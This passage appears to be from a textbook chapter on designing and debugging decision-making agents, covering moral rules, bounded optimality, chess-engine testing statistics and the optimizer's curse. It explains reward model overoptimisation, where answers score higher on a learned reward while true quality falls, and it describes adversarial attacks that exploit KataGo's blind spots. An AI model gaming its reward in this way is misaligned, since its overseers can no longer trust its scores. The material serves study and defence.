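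The time available to decide is also limited. Dennett imagines a philosophy department that has promised a fellowship to the best applicant and receives 250,000 applications. Reading each for 15 minutes would take 62,500 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. The colleagues he asked mostly suggested eliminating many applicants by a crude measure such as grades, using a lottery to cut the rest to 50 or 100, and reading those carefully. This would probably miss the best applicant, but they saw no better way to decide in time. The economist Herbert Simon called this approach, accepting an option that is good enough, "satisficing".

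The department could also argue endlessly about which procedure to use. An agent can estimate whether more thinking is worth the delay, as Russell's Othello program did, but that estimate takes time too. Dennett concludes that deliberation needs "conversation-stoppers", such as "But that would be murder" or "But that would be to break a promise". They save time only if people don't demand a full justification every time. But if nobody may ever question them, a bad rule becomes permanent. Dennett expects only a temporary balance between these dangers. A machine's designer can make the agent obey its rules while it works, and can review those rules between runs.

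The philosopher John Stuart Mill defended calculation in 1861 by comparing moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, which gives sailors astronomical calculations done in advance. Dennett objects that nobody has derived everyday moral rules from a theory in this way. Chess has such an almanac for endings with up to seven pieces, because a computer can work backwards from checkmate. Elsewhere, a designer can test rules in a simulator, but the results depend on the simulator's accuracy and on when the test stops.

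### A borrower that recalculates

Suppose an agent asks for a loan. The table gives the value of each result to the lender and to the agent.

| Result | Lender | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 1 | 1 |
| Loan repaid | 3 | 3 |
| Loan kept | 0 | 4 |

The agent's objective needn't be selfish. It might want to keep the money to buy medicine for someone.

Once the agent has the money, keeping it is worth 4 points to the agent and repaying it is worth 3, so an agent that recalculates then will keep it. For a lender who expects this, lending is worth 0 and refusing is worth 1, so the lender refuses. The agent gets 1 point, while an agent known to repay gets 3. Searching more deeply won't solve this problem, which chess programs never face, because the lender is responding to how it expects the agent to decide later.

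The benefit of being a reliable borrower depends on how well lenders can recognise one. Suppose the lender judges correctly with probability a whether an agent will repay, and lends only to agents it judges reliable. On average, an agent that repays gets

3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a

and one that keeps the money gets

4(1 − a) + a = 4 − 3a

Repaying does better when a is above 0.6. If the lender can only guess, so that a is 0.5, repaying is worth 2 and keeping the money is worth 2.5.

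Repeated dealings can make a rule unnecessary. Suppose the lender never lends again after a default, and the chance of another round after each one is γ. An agent that always repays gets 3/(1 − γ) in total, while one that keeps the first loan gets 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Repaying is better when γ is above 1/3, so an ordinary search will choose to repay if its horizon reaches the later loans. But if both sides know which loan is the last, the agent will keep that one, so the lender won't offer it. The agent then has no reason to repay the loan before it, so the lender won't offer that one either, and so on back to the first.

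### Whether perfect calculators could trust each other

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that this kind of problem arises even among people who all want the best for everyone. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on Singer's *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* sets out the argument. Suppose a visitor asks a resident whether there is a late train. The resident has a reason to tell the truth only if the visitor is likely to believe the answer, and the visitor has a reason to believe it only if the resident is likely to tell the truth. Their shared aim gives them no grounds for either expectation. Hodgson concluded that such people would lose the benefits of honest speech and promises.

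The philosopher Peter Singer replied that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose the visitor asks which of ten buses to take and has an even chance of believing the reply. The truth leads to the right bus half the time. A lie does so only if the visitor disbelieves it and then picks the right bus from the other nine, a chance of 1/18. The resident should therefore tell the truth, and a visitor who works this out has a reason to believe it. An objection in the handout is that a yes-or-no question removes this advantage, since the truth and a lie then both work half the time. But if the visitor is even slightly more likely to believe the reply than to disbelieve it, telling the truth is again better. An agent that joins people who already speak honestly is more likely to be believed than disbelieved, so Hodgson's argument is weak in that case.

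Hodgson's argument about promises is harder to answer. Singer suggested treating a promise as a sincere prediction of what the speaker will do. But according to the handout, "I will do it unless something else turns out better" gives the listener less to plan around than an ordinary promise. Singer also argued that each kept promise helps to preserve a valuable practice. But breaking one promise usually does little damage, so a modest benefit could outweigh this reason. Hodgson's answer was that people could form a habit of keeping promises even when breaking one would do more good, but they would then have partly stopped deciding by consequences. A designer therefore has a good reason to build this habit into the agent.

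### Two agents with the same aim

*Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) illustrates a difficulty besides trust with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. They want the same thing, and neither can influence what the other does.

| | Poof presses | Poof doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff presses | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't press | 0 | 6 |

If Poof doesn't press, Whiff gets 6 by not pressing and 0 by pressing, so Whiff shouldn't press. The same is true for Poof. So if each agent expects the other not to press, neither has a reason to press, although both would prefer the 10. Programs playing Diplomacy have a similar problem when they learn different equilibria.

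Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that consequentialism suits machines because it always gives them one unambiguous right action. In his example, another car is about to hit a self-driving car with five people in it. If a second self-driving car, with one person in it, drives off the road, the first can swerve into the gap and save the five. If the two cars chose separately, both might stay in their lanes, even if each chose the best action given what the other did. The second car's sacrifice would achieve nothing if the first stayed, and the first would hit the second by swerving if the second stayed. Della Foresta's cars avoid this outcome because they are networked and decide jointly.

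J. L. Mackie argued that reasonable, well-meaning agents who know each other to be so would obviously both press. Regan agrees that they should, but points out that the principle of choosing the best act doesn't require it. If Poof doesn't press for any reason, the principle requires Whiff not to press either. An agent that uses probabilities will press if

10p > 6(1 − p)

where p is its estimate of the chance that the other presses. This holds when p is above 3/8, so two agents that assume even chances will both press. But if neither has pressed in the past, both may estimate p as nearly zero and continue not pressing.

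Dividing the credit for a joint result doesn't solve the problem. Suppose at least 60 of 100 agents must take part to produce a benefit of 110, and each could do 1 point of good elsewhere. If 99 are already taking part, the last agent's equal share would be 1.1, so it joins, giving up 1 point of good elsewhere and adding nothing to the result. If the benefit is instead 50 and exactly 59 others are taking part, the next agent's share would be 50/60, or about 0.83, so it does 1 point of good elsewhere and the group loses the 50.

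In Regan's solution, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone else will do. If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure, they both press. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof won't cooperate and won't press, Whiff leaves its own button alone and they get 6. Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the agents who satisfy it always produce the best result they can as a group, however many of them there are. He proves that an adaptable theory must require agents to use a way of deciding, in addition to any requirement that they do the act that meets some description.

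The procedure seems circular, because Whiff can't identify Poof as a cooperator until Poof has identified Whiff. Regan argues over two difficult chapters that the procedure can be made consistent. His guarantee also doesn't cover the side effects of using it, such as the time it takes. Identifying cooperators may be easy for machines that can exchange messages, but a machine that wrongly identifies a partner will press alone and get 0.

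More reasoning can make coordination harder. Dennett borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people sit in separate rooms. Anyone who presses a button gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who didn't press get nothing. If each of the others refrains with probability q, refraining is worth 1,000 × q¹⁹ dollars on average. This is more than $100 when q is above about 0.89, so a 1% doubt about each person isn't enough to justify pressing. But clever people may also worry about one another's doubts, until q falls below that level. Dennett thinks some unquestioning dogmatism would help.

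### Filters, commitments and policies

A *filter* removes actions before the search begins. If a rule forbids keeping borrowed money, the borrower's search can only choose repayment, and a lender who knows about the rule will lend. The filter also saves time. If it removes five of the ten actions available at every step, the number of four-step plans falls from 10,000 to 625. But a filter alone can't solve Regan's problem, because an agent required to press will get 0 if its partner doesn't press.

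With a *commitment*, the agent makes the choice itself but can't change it later. The borrower could arrange automatic repayment from an account it doesn't control. Or it could leave a deposit worth more than 1 point, which it would lose by keeping the money. Keeping the loan would then be worth less than 3 points, so even a borrower that recalculates would repay, and the lender wouldn't have to understand its program. But if the borrower later learns that the money would be worth 40 points if spent on medicine, automatic repayment still takes it. An exception for emergencies helps only if the lender can check that the emergency is real.

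The agent can also choose a whole *policy* by its expected results, including how others respond to it. The usual calculation picks the action a with the highest E[U | a, h], where E[U] is the expected score and h is everything that has happened so far. To choose a policy, the agent picks the π with the highest E[U | π]. In the loan example, if the lender can tell which policy the agent has, a policy of repaying is worth 3 and one of keeping the money is worth 1. An agent that chooses the policy of repaying but returns to the usual calculation after receiving the money will keep it. Choosing by policy therefore works only if the agent keeps following the policy.

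In Regan's case, choosing policies separately has the same problem as choosing acts separately. If Poof's policy is never to press, Whiff's best policy is never to press either. But a designer who installs one policy in both agents can compare the 10 points if both press with the 6 if neither does, and choose the policy of pressing.

Identical policies aren't always best. In another of Regan's examples, the result is 3 if both agents press, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Two agents that always press get 3, and two that each press with probability 0.8 average 3.2. They get 4 under a policy that lets only the agent with the lower serial number press.

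### Separate standards for acts and methods

Philosophers have similarly proposed judging acts by their consequences without using that test for everyday decisions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare described an intuitive level, at which people follow simple principles, and a critical level, at which they calculate consequences to choose those principles and resolve conflicts between them. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who wants to lead the life with the best consequences but need not decide by calculating them. Such a person would change a habit that stopped serving this aim.

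The MIT handout gives the example of parental love. A loving parent will sometimes help their child when the same effort would help a stranger much more. By a consequentialist standard, that act is wrong. But people who could always choose to help the stranger instead would not love their children, and the world would be much worse. The best set of dispositions can therefore include one that sometimes leads to wrong acts.

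Someone who thinks that breaking a rule would be better often has only an estimate, made quickly and with a reason to want a particular answer. The usual objection, that obeying the rule in such a case is mere rule worship, is strong if the person really does know that breaking it would be better. Suppose an agent's apparent exceptions are right 60% of the time, a right one gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 5. Acting on them loses 1.4 points on average, so the agent should follow the rule unless it can recognise the good exceptions more reliably.

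People have to work at both levels and may start calculating whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, whereas a designer can do the critical thinking in advance and give the running agent only the rules. Bernard Williams criticised a version of this arrangement among people as "Government House utilitarianism", in which an elite understands the real reasons for the rules and everyone else just follows them. Secrecy would also defeat the purpose in the loan example, because the lender has to know that the agent will repay.

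### The best program for the machine

The engineering version of this idea is *bounded optimality*. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define the best program for a machine M in a set of environments E as

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

where L_M contains every program the machine can run, and V is the average score for what happens when the machine runs program l. The designer compares the results of whole programs, so the time a program spends thinking counts against it automatically. A chess program that searched to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time first. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs, and at least one of them must have the best average result under tournament conditions.

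Russell and Subramanian give a small example with three ways to reach a decision. A deadline falls at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, and a procedure that hasn't finished by then scores nothing. The last column shows the results a machine twice as fast would give.

| Procedure | Quality of decision | Running time | Average score | Average score at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
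| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

In this example, running several procedures in sequence never beats the best single procedure. The medium procedure is best on the original machine, and the slow one is best on the faster machine. A designer who moves an agent to faster hardware should therefore check whether some decisions now settled by a quick rule would be better left to search.

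Limits on a program can also help it cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, they defect every time, for the same reason that knowing which loan is last rules out all the earlier ones. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that mostly cooperative play can be an equilibrium if the players are programs with limited memory. The result depends on choosing a program instead of choosing each move separately.

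Finding the best program is usually far harder than defining it. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably optimal agents only for very simple tasks, such as sorting mail when the agent has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Under their definition, the environment responds only to the agent's actions. A lender who reads a borrowing agent's code before deciding is responding to the program itself, so the designer would have to include the program in the description of the state.

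## Testing the agent and finding which part failed

A designer can rarely prove that a program is the best one for its machine, so most improvement comes from testing changes. The same bad choice can come from a fault in the agent's objective, evaluation function, search, opponent model or transition model.

### Replacing one part at a time

The designer should check the objective first, by showing people some outcomes that it scores highly and asking whether they want those outcomes. The other tests use the objective to measure how good a choice is, so Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot, which pointed people to the wrong button, would pass them all.

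Next, the designer runs the agent on a fixed set of situations, replaces one part with the best substitute available, and runs the agent again. Suppose the delivery robot has to choose a route in each of 200 recorded situations, and the designer knows the best route for each.

| Part replaced | Best route chosen | Choices improved | Choices made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | | |
| Evaluation function: results of long simulations, at the same depth | 180 | 46 | 6 |
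| Depth: two more steps, with the same evaluation function | 142 | 12 | 10 |
| Opponent model: what the people in the corridor really did | 146 | 13 | 7 |
| Transition model: an accurate simulator | 144 | 14 | 10 |

Here the evaluation function is the weak part. If two more steps had helped as much, the search would have been stopping too early, and the designer would have needed to look for ways to make it faster. If more depth had made the choices worse, the transition model would have been the first part to check, because its errors build up with every step. The designer could have checked it by repeating the depth test with the accurate simulator.

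Replacing the opponent model can greatly change how often an agent wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In one test, KataGo searched very briefly before each move. The attacker won 88% of games when its own search modelled KataGo exactly, and 15% when it treated KataGo as choosing moves without searching.

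Replacing the transition model may change much less. The household agent that Gao and colleagues tested did only 4 percentage points better with true results than with predicted ones, so a better predictor would hardly have helped unless the evaluation function improved too.

Testing parts one at a time can miss a fault that needs two repairs. A designer who raises the penalty for breaking a vase and sees no change may conclude that the penalty is useless, when the robot's model is failing to predict that the vase will break. A sensible change that has no effect is worth testing again together with a change to another part.

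Small differences may also be due to luck. The accurate simulator changed the outcome in 24 situations and improved 14 of them, but 24 tosses of a fair coin give 14 or more heads 27% of the time. The better evaluation function improved 46 of 52 choices, which luck can't plausibly explain.

### Paired games and Elo

Chess programmers have to detect much smaller improvements, so they play the new version of a program against the old one many thousands of times. They convert the new version's share of the points, s, into a difference in Elo rating:

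d = 400 log₁₀[s / (1 − s)]

The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours. If an opening favours White, each version benefits once, so most of the effect cancels. A pair of games gives the new version 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that the project analyses these five results instead of single wins, draws and losses because this saves a lot of games.

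Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a test of a small change that made Stockfish use null-move pruning more often when its position was improving.

| Points from a pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 317 | 10,389 | 22,942 | 10,757 | 331 |

The new version scored 44,934 points in 89,472 games, or 50.22%, which gives

d = 400 log₁₀(0.5022 / 0.4978) ≈ 1.54

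If we treat every game as independent, the standard error is 0.83 Elo points and the 95% range is about −0.1 to 3.2, so the change might be worthless. Using the pairs reduces the standard error to 0.60 and narrows the range to between 0.4 and 2.7. Without pairing, we would have needed nearly twice as many games to get the same precision.

### The sequential test

Nobody knows in advance how many games it will take to test a change. A programmer who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will accept many useless changes, because luck puts most of them ahead at some point. The *sequential probability ratio test* lets the programmer check continuously while limiting such mistakes. The programmer names two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains e₁ points, and tracks the logarithm of the ratio of the results' probability under the second hypothesis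 to their probability under the first. The programmer accepts the change if this number reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, where the results are 19 times more probable under the second hypothesis, and rejects it at −2.94. The chance of accepting a change that gains nothing is then about 5%, as is the chance of rejecting one that gains e₁ points.

When the first hypothesis is zero, the logarithm is approximately

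e₁(d − e₁/2) / SE²

where SE is the standard error. Stockfish used 0 and 2 for this test, on a "normalized" Elo scale that makes the expected length of a test independent of the share of draws and the choice of openings. In these games, 2 points on that scale equal about 1.03 ordinary ones, so the result is

1.03 × (1.54 − 0.515) / 0.598² ≈ 2.95

Stockfish's own figure was 2.94, just enough to pass. The change then passed another test with longer games and stricter hypotheses. Of 1,000 worthless changes, about 50 would pass the fast test by luck, and no more than two or three of those would also pass the slow one.

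Programmers test different hypotheses when they want to remove part of a program. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) lists a simplification of one formula that took 517,472 games to test. The simpler version lost 304 more games than it won but still passed, because the test only had to rule out a meaningful loss.

Few designers outside chess can run half a million trials or need to. The number of games required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference they want to detect, so detecting a gain of 10 points takes about a hundredth as many games as detecting a gain of 1. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests hypotheses of 0 and 10 points for weaker programs, where most useful changes are large.

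### A king-safety term that was switched off

An agent can perform well overall even when one of its parts is broken. Version 1.1 of Carlos Canavessi's chess program Facón added an evaluation penalty for enemy pieces attacking the area around the king, meant for the middlegame, when such attacks are most dangerous. But the function that measured how far the game had progressed returned the opposite of what it should. The penalty was therefore zero throughout the middlegame, and from the first move the program placed its king by the rules for endings, where the king belongs in the centre.

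The *Facón 1.1* release notes (2026) reported a gain of 120 Elo points over version 1.0. That release also improved the search, so the fault did not show in the total. Canavessi fixed it four versions later. According to *Facón 1.5* (2026), the fix alone gained 224 points in games against the unfixed program.

Testing the evaluation function on its own would have caught this in minutes. The designer sets up a middlegame position with an exposed king, prints every term and looks for the penalty. In a forum thread, *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, Canavessi announced a command in version 1.5 that prints the terms. For version 1.6, Canavessi added features one at a time or in small groups and kept only those that gained points in play. Some features based on well-known chess advice failed this test. For example, a bonus for putting a rook behind a passed pawn lost 9 points over 3,020 games.

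Component tests can mislead too. Facón scores a king and bishop against a lone king as more than 3 pawns ahead, although nobody can win that ending. When Canavessi corrected the score to zero, the program lost about 30 Elo points, so he removed the correction. He thinks it made the program less likely to enter positions that lead towards such endings. Because making one part more accurate can weaken the whole program, a designer needs to test both the parts and the whole.

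### Why search finds evaluation errors

A search that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick an overrated one, as the robot did when it compared 100 equally good plans. The overestimate grows with the number of options. If every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The evaluation function is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to include an option with a large positive error.

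Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when each estimate is right on average. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best, and write E for an estimate and V for a true value. Then

E(i) − V(i) ≥ E(i) − V(b) ≥ E(b) − V(b)

The left step holds because b is truly at least as good as i, and the right step holds because i has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero, so the first averages at least zero. An agent that always takes the highest estimate should therefore expect its choices to turn out worse than estimated.

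The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, the overestimate is 0.07. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a fault in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) Errors that the options share also do less harm, as in backgammon, where TD-Gammon misjudged similar positions by similar amounts.

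The usual correction is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate towards the average for options of that kind:

corrected estimate = m + (E − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values around it, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose routes are worth 5 points on average, with a τ of 1. The robot estimates a familiar route at 7 with a σ of 0.5, and an untried one at 8 with a σ of 2. The corrected estimates are 5 + 2 × 0.8 = 6.6 and 5 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.6, so the robot takes the familiar route. If both errors had been the same size, shrinkage would have lowered both estimates without changing their order. The lower figures would still matter if the robot had to compare its best route with something of known value, such as staying put.

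Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the designer can get these probabilities. An agent that makes many similar decisions can estimate them from its own records of predictions and results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested one such correction in simulations and at the technology company Meta. It removed more of the bias than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. For a single unusual decision there may be no records, so the designer can instead have a separate evaluator rescore the winning option. Choosing the option doesn't bias the new score, as long as the two evaluators don't make the same mistakes.

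### When deeper search chooses worse

In minimax, each player's choices can amplify evaluation errors. Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied this in the early 1980s with artificial games in which every final position is a win or a loss at random, independently of its neighbours. They found that searching deeper could lead to worse decisions, which researchers call *lookahead pathology*.

Suppose every position has two moves, and the player to move can win 61.8% of positions at every level. (With two moves, this is the only share that stays the same from one level to the next.) The evaluation function is wrong about the winner 10% of the time. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions the opponent can win, so to recognise a loss the search normally has to judge both correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The search is right more often about won positions, but not by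 enough to keep its overall error rate from rising above 10%.

| Plies searched | Positions judged wrongly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |

If the search reached the end of the game it would make no errors at all, but until then each extra ply does harm.

Chess mostly escapes lookahead pathology because its positions are not independent. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead two plies later, so the search compares groups of similar positions and a single error matters less. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises later work by Nau and others, which found the problem worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation function with few distinct values. Chess has many moves per position, but its evaluation functions give many distinct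 scores.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, still found situations where looking ahead led to worse decisions in two chess endings, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* describes a version of minimax that detects such situations and searches less deeply in them. In kalah, it made better decisions than ordinary minimax when this pathology was strong.

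More search can also make Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan found that this often happened in artificial games they built, in which a wrong move at a critical moment loses. They proved that it can happen even with a perfect evaluation function, because a search that explores too evenly averages good replies with bad ones. The proof requires an exploration constant of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, far above anything a designer would use, so the experiments are better evidence of a practical risk. A designer can test for this problem by playing the agent against itself at different search depths and changing nothing else.

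### Over-optimising a learned reward

When no program can check the result, designers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people would prefer, and then search for answers that it scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers more strongly for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

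When the agent simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true quality of its choice roughly follows

d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how much the chosen answers differ from the agent's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality is 0.83 for 10 answers, 1.00 for 100, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.81 for 10,000. Larger reward models, and those with more training data, allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

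These experiments used language models that are now very old, but the problem has continued. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi found that collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model reduced the problem, though each round helped less than the one before. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 tests of web research agents, scoring more proposals sometimes made the results worse. For questions whose answers a program can only partly check, Wei and colleagues recommend judging a line of reasoning by its weakest step, so that one overrated step can't make up for a bad one.

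A more accurate verifier delays the fall, and a second judge that the search never uses can detect it. Once the second judge's scores stop rising, the designer should stop adding search.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A search finds the errors described so far without anyone intending it, but an opponent can also look for them deliberately. Average results are a poor guide to what such an opponent could do, because they depend on which opponents were played. *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a forum report, describes 2,000 fast games in which Stockfish 13 scored 59.6% overall but between 34% and 78% against individual programs. Some of that spread is luck, since each opponent played only a share of the games, but the overall score also hid real weaknesses.

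Wang and colleagues looked for the worst case directly by training an attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They used only the attacker's moves as training data, so that it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

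The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained another attacker against the protected version. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo had.

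| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of the games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Its search relied on a network that evaluated the ring incorrectly, so it usually found the danger too late.

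An opponent that scores 97% against KataGo should be about 600 points stronger by the Elo formula, yet human amateurs beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy from its games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Keeping a program's network secret would therefore not have been enough to protect it.

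KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences:

- KataGo's developer added more such positions over the following year. A newly trained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, using a larger ring. Another attacker beat an earlier version with a trick that had nothing to do with rings.
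- The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer and trained it to professional level. Ring attacks beat it too, so the original type of network was not the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots.

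People can easily defend against these variations once they know the idea, but the networks seem to have learned each one separately. The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks, and both teams found programs harder to exploit when they searched more. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, although researchers had expected them to be unusually robust because they train against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

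An attacker that wins 97% of its games against a program shows that the program is highly exploitable, but a program that withstands one attacker may still lose to a better one. If people could gain from exploiting an agent, its designer should therefore have it attacked before release and again after every repair. If nobody has a reason to exploit it, average results on realistic cases are more informative, provided the cases include rare situations where a mistake would be serious.

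### From symptom to remedy

The table lists likely causes, and the designer should run the test before changing anything.

| Symptom | Likely faulty part | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices score well but people dislike the results | Objective | Show people high-scoring outcomes | Change the objective, then retest everything |
| Choices are poor at every depth | Evaluation function | Substitute a better one at the same depth; print each term | Repair the faulty term, refit the weights or add features |
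| The agent gives things up to delay a loss | Where the search stops (the horizon effect) | Search the same position several plies deeper | Extend forced lines and stop only in quiet positions |
| More depth makes choices worse, but not with an accurate simulator | Transition model | Compare predictions with recorded results, step by step | Look less far ahead, replan often and collect more data |
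| More depth makes choices worse even with exact rules | Evaluation function, or a search that averages too much | Play the agent against itself at different depths | Use finer scores, search less deeply there or explore less |
| The agent does well against copies of itself and badly with people | Opponent model | Replace predicted replies with recorded ones | Learn from human behaviour and limit reliance on the prediction |
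| The best action is never among those searched | Action proposals | Add the action by hand | Propose more varied actions |
| Chosen plans regularly turn out worse than predicted | Selection among noisy estimates | Compare predictions with results for chosen plans and for random ones | Shrink the estimates or score the winner again |
| The learned score rises while quality falls | Reward model or verifier | Use a judge that the search never uses | Limit the search and retrain on new judgements |
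| Average results are excellent but one opponent keeps winning | A blind spot in the evaluation function or policy | Train an attacker against a fixed copy | Train on the positions it finds, then attack again |
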